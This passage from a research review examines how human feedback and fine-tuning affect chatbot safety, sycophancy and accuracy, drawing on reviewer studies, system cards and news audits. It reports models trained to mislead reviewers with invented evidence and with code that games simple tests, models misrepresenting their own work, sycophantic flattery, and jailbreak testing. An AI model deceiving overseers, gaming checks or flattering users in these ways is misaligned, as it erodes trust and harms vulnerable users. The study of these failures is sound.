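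It is harder to say how far this applies to current commercial chatbots. The pre-training experiments used models with 1.7 billion parameters or fewer, and Sam and colleagues' models solved less than 8% of the school mathematics problems on a standard test. Guo and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters and leave open whether the largest models are as fragile. Companies also use much more preference training and reinforcement learning than most of these experiments did. A larger model might retain its refusals better, or it might be better at inferring harmful answers from safe text, which the small models did in Li and colleagues' invented world.

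"Unlearning" is also a demanding standard, and not always desirable, because a chatbot that had no information about poisons couldn't warn anyone about them. The pre-training methods that worked best, markers and reflections, leave such information in place and make the model better at detecting when it is about to misuse that information. Like fine-tuning, these methods suppress harmful answers, but their effect lasts longer under later training.

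Durable refusals matter more when people outside the company can fine-tune the model. A company that keeps its chatbot's parameters private can test each new version and add more safety examples if the refusals have weakened. If it publishes the parameters or lets customers fine-tune the model, someone who only wants a better mathematics tutor may weaken the refusals without testing for it.

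## Studies of the human reviewers

Reviewers' demonstrations and judgements determine which requests a model learns to refuse and which claims it learns to avoid. Reviewers often disagree about what is harmful, and some errors are very hard for them to catch.

### The people who trained InstructGPT

OpenAI found its roughly 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Ouyang and colleagues describe a screening test in which candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers, wrote replies to delicate prompts, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement with its own researchers on flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies.

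A test like this favours people who already judge answers as the company's researchers do. The researchers also wrote the instructions and answered questions about unclear cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were therefore aligning the model partly to their own preferences.

Most of the contractors spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, none were 65 or over, and nearly 90% had a university degree. OpenAI said it could not legally hire contractors by demographic group, so it asked them which groups they knew about.

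### What 72.6% agreement means

The reviewers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If they had chosen between two answers at random, they would have agreed half the time.

A simple model helps interpret the figure. Suppose every comparison is equally hard, and each reviewer independently picks the answer that most reviewers would prefer with probability q. Two reviewers then agree with probability

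q² + (1 − q)²,

which is 0.726 when q is about 0.84. Only one person judged most of the comparisons, so roughly one label in six would go against the majority's choice. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, and many of these labels probably concern close calls, where the choice matters less.

Screening doesn't seem to have made reviewers more consistent. A separate group of contractors who had not taken the screening test agreed with one another 77.3% of the time.

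OpenAI also checked whether its reward models had learned the tastes of particular reviewers. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the reviewers whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other reviewers. The small difference suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences shared among the reviewers, who were contractors, but it doesn't show that people outside this group would share them.

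Reviewers' random mistakes partly cancel out over tens of thousands of comparisons, but consistent differences between groups of reviewers do not. If 60% of reviewers prefer a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one, the reward model learns to score the blunt answer higher, and reinforcement learning then makes the chatbot blunter with everyone. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that reviewers from a minority group might deserve more weight when a text particularly affects that group.

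### Disagreement about safety

Most labelling projects ask only three to five people about each item, too few to measure differences between groups of people. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 people in the United States to rate the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They discarded the ratings of 19 people for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the ratings from the remaining 104 people, just over 60% were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

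In one conversation, a tester suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when the tester returned. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) reports that 61 of the 104 raters called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters.

With small panels, the label would depend heavily on who was on them. At those rates, a majority vote of three Black raters would label the conversation unsafe about 78% of the time, compared with about 30% for three White raters. Larger panels would make each group's verdict more predictable, but a company would still have to decide which group's verdict to use.

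Google's trust and safety experts also labelled the conversations. Their label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of cases. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30%, and the reverse was true in 4%. The crowd may have missed real risks. But the experts also write the guidelines for raters, so they may have applied the company's rules more strictly. Either way, a chatbot trained on this crowd's labels would probably learn to allow some things that the experts would not.

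### Training on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether differences between raters carry over into the model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender on five scales, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness. Raters gave different scores to the same answer in 85% of cases. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black raters rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White raters did.

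The researchers then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train separate copies of seven models on different groups' ratings, using the same number from each group. Copies trained on women's ratings did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than copies trained on men's. On emotional awareness, copies trained on liberals' ratings did 5.0 points better than copies trained on conservatives', and copies trained on White raters' ratings did 4.7 points better than copies trained on Black raters'. These differences are modest, and members of the same group also disagreed a lot with each other.

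How the researchers combined the ratings had a larger effect. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes. If one person in three finds an answer offensive, a majority vote discards that rating. However, keeping every rating also left about three times as many to train on, which may account for some of the gain.

### Whose opinions a model reflects

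Fine-tuning can also shift the opinions a chatbot expresses. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls and compared their answers with those of 60 demographic groups. They averaged the following score over the questions:

score = 1 − W/(N − 1).

N is the number of options. W, the distance between the two sets of answers, is the average number of steps along the scale needed to turn one into the other. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always picks the next option scores 0.67, and one that always picks the opposite end scores 0.

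These are the scores for one of OpenAI's base models, davinci, and for text-davinci-003, which the company trained with human feedback:

| Group | Base model | Trained with feedback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

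The table shows that the model trained with human feedback matched all of these groups less well, though it moved away from liberals and high earners the least. This complicates the view, for which people often cite this study, that human feedback moved models towards liberal views.

The score fell in every case, largely because this model usually assigned more than 99% of its probability to a single option. For example, its answers showed over 99% approval of Joe Biden, which is far more uniform than the views of Democrats.

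Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups the model matched best resemble InstructGPT's contractors, who were mostly young and well educated. They don't conclude that the contractors caused the shift, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed the data or reviewers behind its commercial models. Other evidence complicates that explanation. The contractor survey included no one aged 65 or over, and the models matched that group poorly, but so did base models. A model that AI21 Labs had trained with human feedback still behaved much like a base model.

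Differences between reviewers affect what they count as an insult, or as misleading advice on a controversial subject, much as similar differences affect opinions about a president, which are neither harmful nor false.

### A preference for agreement

Reviewers who often agree may still judge answers badly, because they may share a bias. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues argued in 2023 that people reward sycophantic answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises their evidence. Five leading chatbots were consistently sycophantic on four kinds of writing task. In Anthropic's public comparison data, a match with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People and reward models also sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic answer over a correct one.

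Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, point out that the researchers in that study had explicitly instructed a model to deceive people. The human tests therefore show that a model can mislead reviewers when told to, but not how often ordinary answers mislead them.

A larger study from Meta found only a weak preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to score how far answers agreed with claims that users had made. The scorer matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test examples. They applied it to three sets of human comparisons:

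| Who compared the answers | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers playing users (Anthropic) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Members of the public (Chatbot Arena) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Some of this preference is harmless, since a good answer should agree with a user who is right. It is more worrying when the user is wrong. When users made invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

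When the claims had serious consequences, the preference for agreement fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in Anthropic's data but rose from 7.8 to 16.3 in Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that a general human liking for flattery is too simple an explanation. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so they may find agreement more pleasant than paid annotators do.

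A weak preference in the data can still have a large effect on a model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formal account of how optimisation amplifies a bias that the reward model has learned from comparisons. A rough calculation shows how strong this can be. If ties count as half, the more agreeable answer wins 55.3% of the comparisons in Anthropic's data. A reward model that learned only this would give it a lead of

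ln(0.553/0.447) = 0.21.

In the earlier formula for ideal reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β, this lead multiplies the relative probability of the agreeable answer by exp(0.21/β). If β is 0.1 and the two answers started out equally likely, the agreeable one ends up at about 89% and the other at 11%. This isn't a forecast, because a real reward model also scores accuracy and many other qualities, but it shows how a difference of 10.6 points in the data could become much larger in the chatbot's answers.

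### When wrong answers become more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning could make a model better at persuading reviewers without making it more accurate. On a reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. On a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. The researchers paid them more for correct judgements.

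The models had already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so the comparison shows the effect of the reinforcement learning that followed:

| Task | Source of the reward | Reviewers' error rate: before | After | Wrong answers approved: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
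| Programming | Two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Reviewers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers overall, although the models were barely more accurate. In one of the reading experiments, the reviewers ended up doing worse than chance. They spent at least as long on the newer answers, so lack of effort doesn't explain these results.

The trained models' invented evidence was more convincing, and their arguments contradicted themselves less often. Their programs were harder to read but more likely to pass the simple tests that reviewers wrote. A reward for passing two easy tests correlated more strongly with reviewers' ratings (0.59) than the program's true correctness did (0.49).

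In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported serious problems with this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models had not seen the passages at all, so they could not check whether the chatbot's answers were right. The chatbot therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. On the programming task, the code had also cut short about a third of the prompts.

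Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes. They switched to a newer Llama model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the text again, the newer model's accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as its reward rose.

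This result substantially weakens the original study as evidence about ordinary preference training. It doesn't overturn the whole study, because Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments and none of the tests with people. The original study's first author told them that the passages were left out deliberately, because human judges in earlier research had not seen the full text either.

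The two studies are compatible if the result depends on what the reward model can check. A reward model can reward accuracy if it can compare an answer with its source, but if it has only the argument, it can reward little except how convincing the argument sounds. Reviewers of real chatbots sometimes have the same problem, for example when they judge a biography of an obscure person without time to look up each date. Expert reviewers, search tools and longer time limits should help.

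Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in commercial systems, through feedback from users rather than paid annotators. The best-known case is probably the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, which OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

### Pay and working conditions

In January 2023, TIME reported that Kenyan workers at Sama, an outsourcing company, had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse for OpenAI. OpenAI used their labels to train a filter that detects toxic text, which it wanted for screening ChatGPT's answers and training data. The workers weren't writing demonstrations or ranking ChatGPT's answers, so TIME's report isn't evidence of the quality of the fine-tuning data, though it is important evidence of the burden on workers of making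 ChatGPT less toxic.

InstructGPT's contractors described their work more favourably. About 90% of the 19 who answered the survey agreed that their pay was fair, though nearly a third found the work repetitive. More than half the team did not answer, and unhappy contractors may have been less willing to respond to their employer's survey, even though it was anonymous.

Other workers report much worse conditions. In the United States, the Communications Workers of America union's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists low wages, unpaid training, time pressure, unclear evaluation standards and a lack of mental health protections among workers' complaints. It also says that workers value the flexibility. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP published in Dawn, describes the labelling behind systems that can, for instance, write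 autopsy reports.

News outlets were still reporting on data workers' poor conditions in 2026. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, described Kenyan workers as the underpaid labour behind AI training, content moderation and sex chatbots, and reported on the Data Labelers Association's efforts to improve their conditions. In October, The Cairo Review's *AI's Dark Secrets* (2026) called for multinational companies to protect data workers and be accountable for their wellbeing. The same month, Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026) covered accusations that Scale AI had spied on people who train AI. On 2 December, Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, reported on Data Workers United, a new initiative to connect these workers across countries and support them in labour disputes.

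These reports cover chatbot reviewers along with other workers, such as people who sort images or moderate social media. Low pay and distressing material are serious problems whether or not they affect the training data. Time pressure is more directly relevant to accuracy, because a reviewer with a few minutes per answer can judge its tone but can't check many facts.

### Written rules and AI feedback

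Developers have moved some of the work from reviewers to written rules and other models. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, for example, includes rules for resolving conflicts between instructions. Because the document is public, outsiders can compare a chatbot's answers with the company's stated intentions, but they can't tell from it how reviewers apply the rules or how much any particular rule affects training.

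Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* showed how a model could apply such rules in place of people. Anthropic started with a model already trained on human feedback to be helpful. The model answered harmful requests, criticised its own answers against a written principle, and revised them. Anthropic used the revised answers as demonstrations for SFT. In the later preference training, a model compared pairs of answers against the principles and chose the less harmful one. Training for helpfulness still used human comparisons.

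OpenAI took this further with deliberative alignment, which it described in December 2024. A model receives a request along with the relevant safety rules, then writes out how the rules apply before answering. Another model checks the results against the rules and discards poor ones. OpenAI uses the rest for supervised fine-tuning but removes the rules from the prompts, so that the trained model learns to recall them. During reinforcement learning, a model given the rules grades the answers. People write the rules but don't need to write demonstrations or label individual answers.

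These methods spare people from reading a lot of disturbing text. They also make policy changes easier, because a company can generate new training data from a revised rule without retraining a team of reviewers. An AI judge probably also applies a rule more uniformly than 40 contractors would. But if the judge misreads the rule, it may make the same mistake thousands of times, and there would be no disagreement between reviewers to reveal the problem.

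Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that well-meant instructions can make an AI judge favour flattery. They chose 20 values likely to have this effect, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using judges instructed either to emphasise or to play down a value. After 1,000 training steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the judges emphasised these values than when they played them down. The effect was modest, especially since the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. Human reviewers might well respond to the same instructions in a similar way.

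Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much of their training data people still write or judge. People supplied all of InstructGPT's demonstrations and comparisons, while other models supplied most of Olmo 3's. But Olmo 3 comes from a non-profit research institute, which may rely on models more than a company that can afford large teams of reviewers.

Human reviewers are still in demand, and some of that demand has shifted towards specialists. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (October 2026) described a workforce behind ChatGPT and Gemini that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. OpenAI has also had clinicians review answers to users in distress. Specialists should catch errors that a general reviewer would miss, though they may still disagree with one another about what a good answer is.

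Counting labels also understates people's influence, because a few human judgements can guide a very large number of automatic ones. Meta's sycophancy scorer used 27 examples that the researchers had selected by hand, and it graded more than 41,000 conversations.

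## Evidence from chatbots in public use

ChatGPT's answers depend on more than fine-tuning, because OpenAI adds filters, web search and hidden instructions called a system prompt. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company uses several layers of protection so that all of them would have to fail before something went wrong.

Combining fine-tuning with other safeguards is sensible engineering, but it makes the record of a finished product hard to interpret. According to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), most of the effective testing and mitigation happens after pre-training, because filters on the training text can't deal with harms that depend on context. That stage includes fine-tuning, output filters and monitoring, so the report's claim doesn't show how much fine-tuning contributes.

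### From GPT-4 to GPT-6

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that in its internal tests the model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content and 40% more likely to give factual answers. These are relative changes, so a fall from 50% to 9% and a fall from 5% to 0.9% would both be 82% reductions.

GPT-4 also had a new base model and a new source of reward. During reinforcement learning, a GPT-4 classifier compared answers with a written rubric and rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones. The 82% figure therefore reflects at least two changes. For truthfulness, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 has a more useful comparison because it includes the base model. That model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, so most of the gain came with post-training.

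OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used difficult conversations based on real ones, because its older safety tests had become too easy, and ran them without the product's filters and other outside safeguards. Astra responded at least as safely as Sol across the categories of harmful request. It was also less likely to refuse harmless requests or add needless warnings, so the improvement can't simply come from refusing more often.

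Testing without filters removes one of the main difficulties with product evidence, but the base model is still a problem. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes at every stage, from the mix of pre-training data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. It attributes resistance to jailbreaks more specifically to new safety training. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking model that wasn't used in that training, so Astra hadn't just learned to recognise familiar attacks.

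OpenAI also tested attackers that adjust their approach over several turns and can try again. The model passes only if it resists every attempt. If attempts are independent, a model that resists each one 99% of the time would resist all of 100 attempts only about 37% of the time, so a high average score is much less reassuring when the user is persistent.

To measure factual errors, OpenAI reran ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. Astra's new answers contained errors substantially less often than Sol's, and repeated the flagged mistake significantly less often. OpenAI warns that the absolute error rates on these conversations would be far higher than in ordinary use, because each conversation was selected for a model's mistake.

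The same system card covers models' false accounts of their own work, which TruthfulQA doesn't test. When OpenAI gave the models a task that needed an unavailable search tool, Sol failed to admit the tool was unavailable ten times as often as Astra. In coding tasks, Sol misrepresented what it had done four times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without an instruction it normally includes in its products to discourage such deception. Users get the model and the instruction together, so they can't tell which one made an answer honest.

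Companies' own measurements can also be wrong. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had misconfigured the original runs. On the version for clinicians, Astra scored 64.7 and Sol 60.5. Those scores include a penalty for length, because longer answers have more chances to earn points. Without the penalty, Astra would have scored 68.2.

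Nobody can join these results into a single record from GPT-4 to the present, because OpenAI changes its test prompts, policies and graders, and advises against comparing scores across system cards. It also changes the models quickly, so an outside study that takes six months will usually describe a product that has since changed. Astra's card appeared on 3 September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

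### Replies to people in mental distress

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, to respond better to users with signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thoughts or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. People with relevant expertise wrote and rated answers, and the company trained the model to follow detailed guidelines. This is the closest recent case in a major product to the process OpenAI described in 2023.

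OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners, from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who had practised in 60 countries. Each did one or more of four jobs: writing ideal answers, analysing the model's answers, rating the safety of answers from different models, and giving general advice. OpenAI also wrote guides, which it calls taxonomies, to what good and bad replies look like.

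In one of its examples, a user believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The updated model's reply acknowledges the user's fear but says plainly that no aircraft or outside force can do this. It suggests a calming exercise and talking to a professional or a friend, and gives a crisis line number. A reply that confirmed the belief would have been both untruthful and harmful.

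OpenAI measured the improvement by running an automatic grader on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, estimating the change in real traffic, and having psychiatrists and psychologists judge about 1,800 answers. The fourth column below is calculated from the second and third.

| Area | Good replies, automatic test: August model | October model | Fall in bad replies on that test | Fall in real traffic (estimate) | Fall since GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
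|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | 80% | 42% |

The clinicians found the smallest improvement in every area. The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the clinicians' baseline was GPT-4o, an older model, while the baseline for the other two measures was the August version of GPT-5. But there are good reasons to expect the automatic test to overstate the improvement.

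Part of the jump from 27% to 92% may come from the choice of conversations, because OpenAI built its tests around cases that existing models were handling badly. Suppose two models each fail on a random 20% of prompts. On a test made up only of the older model's failures, that model would score 0% and the newer one 80%, although neither is better. Real failures are less random than this, so the effect would be smaller.

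The grader also scored answers against the taxonomies, which OpenAI had used to teach the model, so a high score shows that the model learned what OpenAI wanted. Judging whether OpenAI wanted the right thing falls to the clinicians, who agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of answers. InstructGPT's contractors agreed at a similar rate, 72.6%, though they were ranking replies, while the clinicians were classing them as desirable or undesirable.

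Such disagreement can also make a real improvement look smaller. Under the simple model used earlier for InstructGPT's reviewers, 74% agreement means that each clinician departs from the majority view about 15% of the time. If the true share of bad replies fell from 40% to 10%, individual clinicians would report a fall from 43% to 22%, so a 75% reduction would look like a 49% reduction. The clinicians' figures may therefore understate the reduction, while the automatic ones probably overstate it.

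OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) offers a partial check because it includes two self-harm tests that OpenAI already had when it launched the August model. Bad replies fell from 12.6% to 6.7% on the test covering users who express an intention to harm themselves, and from 19.5% to 11.0% on the test covering requests for instructions. Both reductions are a little under half, in the same range as the clinicians' results. A cautious reading is that the update roughly halved bad replies in difficult conversations, and perhaps did better.

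The estimates from real traffic depend on finding the relevant conversations, which are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages indicate possible psychosis or mania. If a detector caught 90% of these messages and wrongly flagged 0.1% of all others, only about one in twelve of its flags would be correct. OpenAI acknowledges that its system flags some harmless conversations and that small differences in method can change the results considerably.

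In the same period, OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take breaks. For self-harm, it credits the 65% fall measured in real traffic to "additional safeguards and the improved model". The automatic tests compared two versions of the model, so they are better evidence about training, but they can't show which kind of training helped. Clinicians' written answers would suit supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and their ratings would suit preference training, but OpenAI says only that it post-trained the model.

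The company also left out how many answers the clinicians wrote and how many of the 170 did each job. It gave the percentage by which bad replies fell in real traffic, but not how common they had been. It also didn't report how often the new model mistook ordinary sadness for an emergency. Without that figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model got better at recognising distress or just became more cautious. Olmo 3 Think's refusals raised the same problem.

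Replies also improved in areas unrelated to mental health. For example, the share of acceptable answers on OpenAI's test of sexually exploitative content rose from 78.5% to 91.0%. Either training on distress carried over to other subjects, or the update included other safety training.

The update did not improve factual accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, correct answers fell from 46% to 44%, and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. These changes are small, and any part of the update might have caused them. Still, the update made ChatGPT's replies to people in distress much safer without improving its recall of facts, which is good evidence from a real product for treating harmful and untruthful answers as separate problems.

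OpenAI later introduced safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise risks of self-harm or violence that become clear only over time. It now tests models with simulated users who react to each reply, so that a conversation can go wrong gradually. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these tests, which cover the same three areas as the 2025 update.

### The update that flattered users

Six months before that revision, OpenAI's use of people's judgements had made ChatGPT worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. It withdrew the update days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an unusually frank account of what happened.

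For each update, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning with a reward that combines signals such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer beats a flattering one by 1 point on the main signal, but loses to it by 2 points on user feedback. If feedback makes up a quarter of the reward, the honest answer comes out ahead:

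0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25.

If feedback makes up 40% and the signals themselves stay the same, the result is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and training favours flattery. OpenAI has not published the real weights, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. It had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. It also thinks ChatGPT's memory of past conversations can make sycophancy worse in some cases.

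The warning signs before launch were weak. The automatic tests of behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers were concerned about a change in tone and style, and some thought the model felt "slightly off", but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for it, even though staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI gave the users' reaction more weight than the testers' concerns and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

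OpenAI's safety tests mostly measured whether a malicious user could get the model to do direct harm, so a model that told a vulnerable person what they wanted to hear could pass. OpenAI also tested for hallucination, but mainly to track progress, and a bad result would not necessarily have stopped a launch. The company has since promised to treat such problems as reasons to hold a model back.

Together with the October revision, the episode suggests that who judges the answers, and for what purpose, matters more than whether the judges are human. The clinicians judged replies by what would help someone in distress, whereas users clicked a button to show whether they liked an answer to their own question, much like the Chatbot Arena voters who preferred agreement with their invalid moral claims. The fault lay in the reward signals, so the episode isn't evidence against SFT on good demonstrations.

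OpenAI's response shows why outsiders struggle to study fine-tuning through a product. Late on the Sunday, it changed the system prompt, which removed much of the bad behaviour, but it did not begin restoring the earlier model until the Monday. Anyone who compared ChatGPT on Saturday with ChatGPT on Monday morning would have seen a large improvement that involved no training. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised changes to both training and system prompts.

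### Errors in answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is one of the largest international audits of chatbots' answers about the news. The two organisations worked with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. They put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, and journalists rated 2,709 answers.

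The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, though not all of these problems were false statements. The most common problem, in 31% of answers, was poor sourcing, such as a link to a page that didn't support the claim. Significant inaccuracies appeared in 20% of answers. The rate of inaccuracies was similar for all four chatbots, between 18% and 22%, but Gemini's sourcing was far worse than the others'.

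Some of the errors were basic. Weeks after Pope Francis died in April 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named him as the current pope in at least one answer. Copilot did so while also giving the date of his death, so it seems to have had the right information and failed to use it. A chatbot needs a working search tool to get this right, because reviewers can't teach a model about events after its training. Reviewers can still teach it to check, or to warn that its information may be old.

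Gemini made a different mistake when one broadcaster asked it why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. It called this a misconception and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. But two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. Developers want chatbots to correct false premises in users' questions, but Gemini treated a true premise as false.

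The audit does not measure everyday accuracy. The broadcasters picked the questions, and the share of answers with significant problems other than sourcing ranged from 9% for a question about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup to 48% for one about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Each prompt also included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which may have caused some of the sourcing errors. And the journalists were judging how chatbots that compete with their employers had handled their employers' work.

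The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Between the two tests, the share of answers in the BBC's own set with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, the overall fall is too large to be chance, but the fall in inaccuracies could be. Better fine-tuning is only one possible reason for the improvement, because the BBC had switched from paid versions of some chatbots to free ones, and the companies had changed the models and the products around them.

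Chatbots also became less likely to decline to answer, refusing 3% of questions in the BBC's first round and 0.5% in the larger study. The EBU cites a similar finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, that chatbots failed to answer 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later. NewsGuard links the change to web search. A chatbot that can search the web has less reason to decline, but it will also repeat unreliable pages it finds. Gekhman and colleagues taught their model to answer "I don't know", but this is of little help if a chatbot can always find something to say by searching.

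The EBU wanted to repeat the audit regularly, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reported that the EBU was still relying on the 2025 results in July 2026, when it called for AI companies to be accountable for accuracy. By then, 10% of people in a large international survey were using chatbots for news.

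More recent British results are better, though they come from different questions. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff rated the answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions, on subjects such as asylum support. But the chatbots sometimes presented old rules as current, or gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as though they applied to all of it.

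Full Fact repeated its tests daily and found a few cases in which a chatbot's answer clearly changed between attempts. Companies don't retrain their models every night, so such changes are more likely to come from different search results or from chance in how a model picks words. A single test could record either answer and wouldn't show that the answer varies.

Chatbots do worse with new rumours. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several of them repeated false claims about AI-generated images and wars, before and after its fact-checkers published corrections. The same month, *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) described chatbots that got the facts right but left out context, which gave conspiracy theories some legitimacy. Many of those answers would pass a test that checks each claim separately.

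### Lawsuits over harmful answers

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their state courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they say the chatbot can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage users to harm themselves or others. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that they also allege it has helped users plan violent attacks, including mass shootings.

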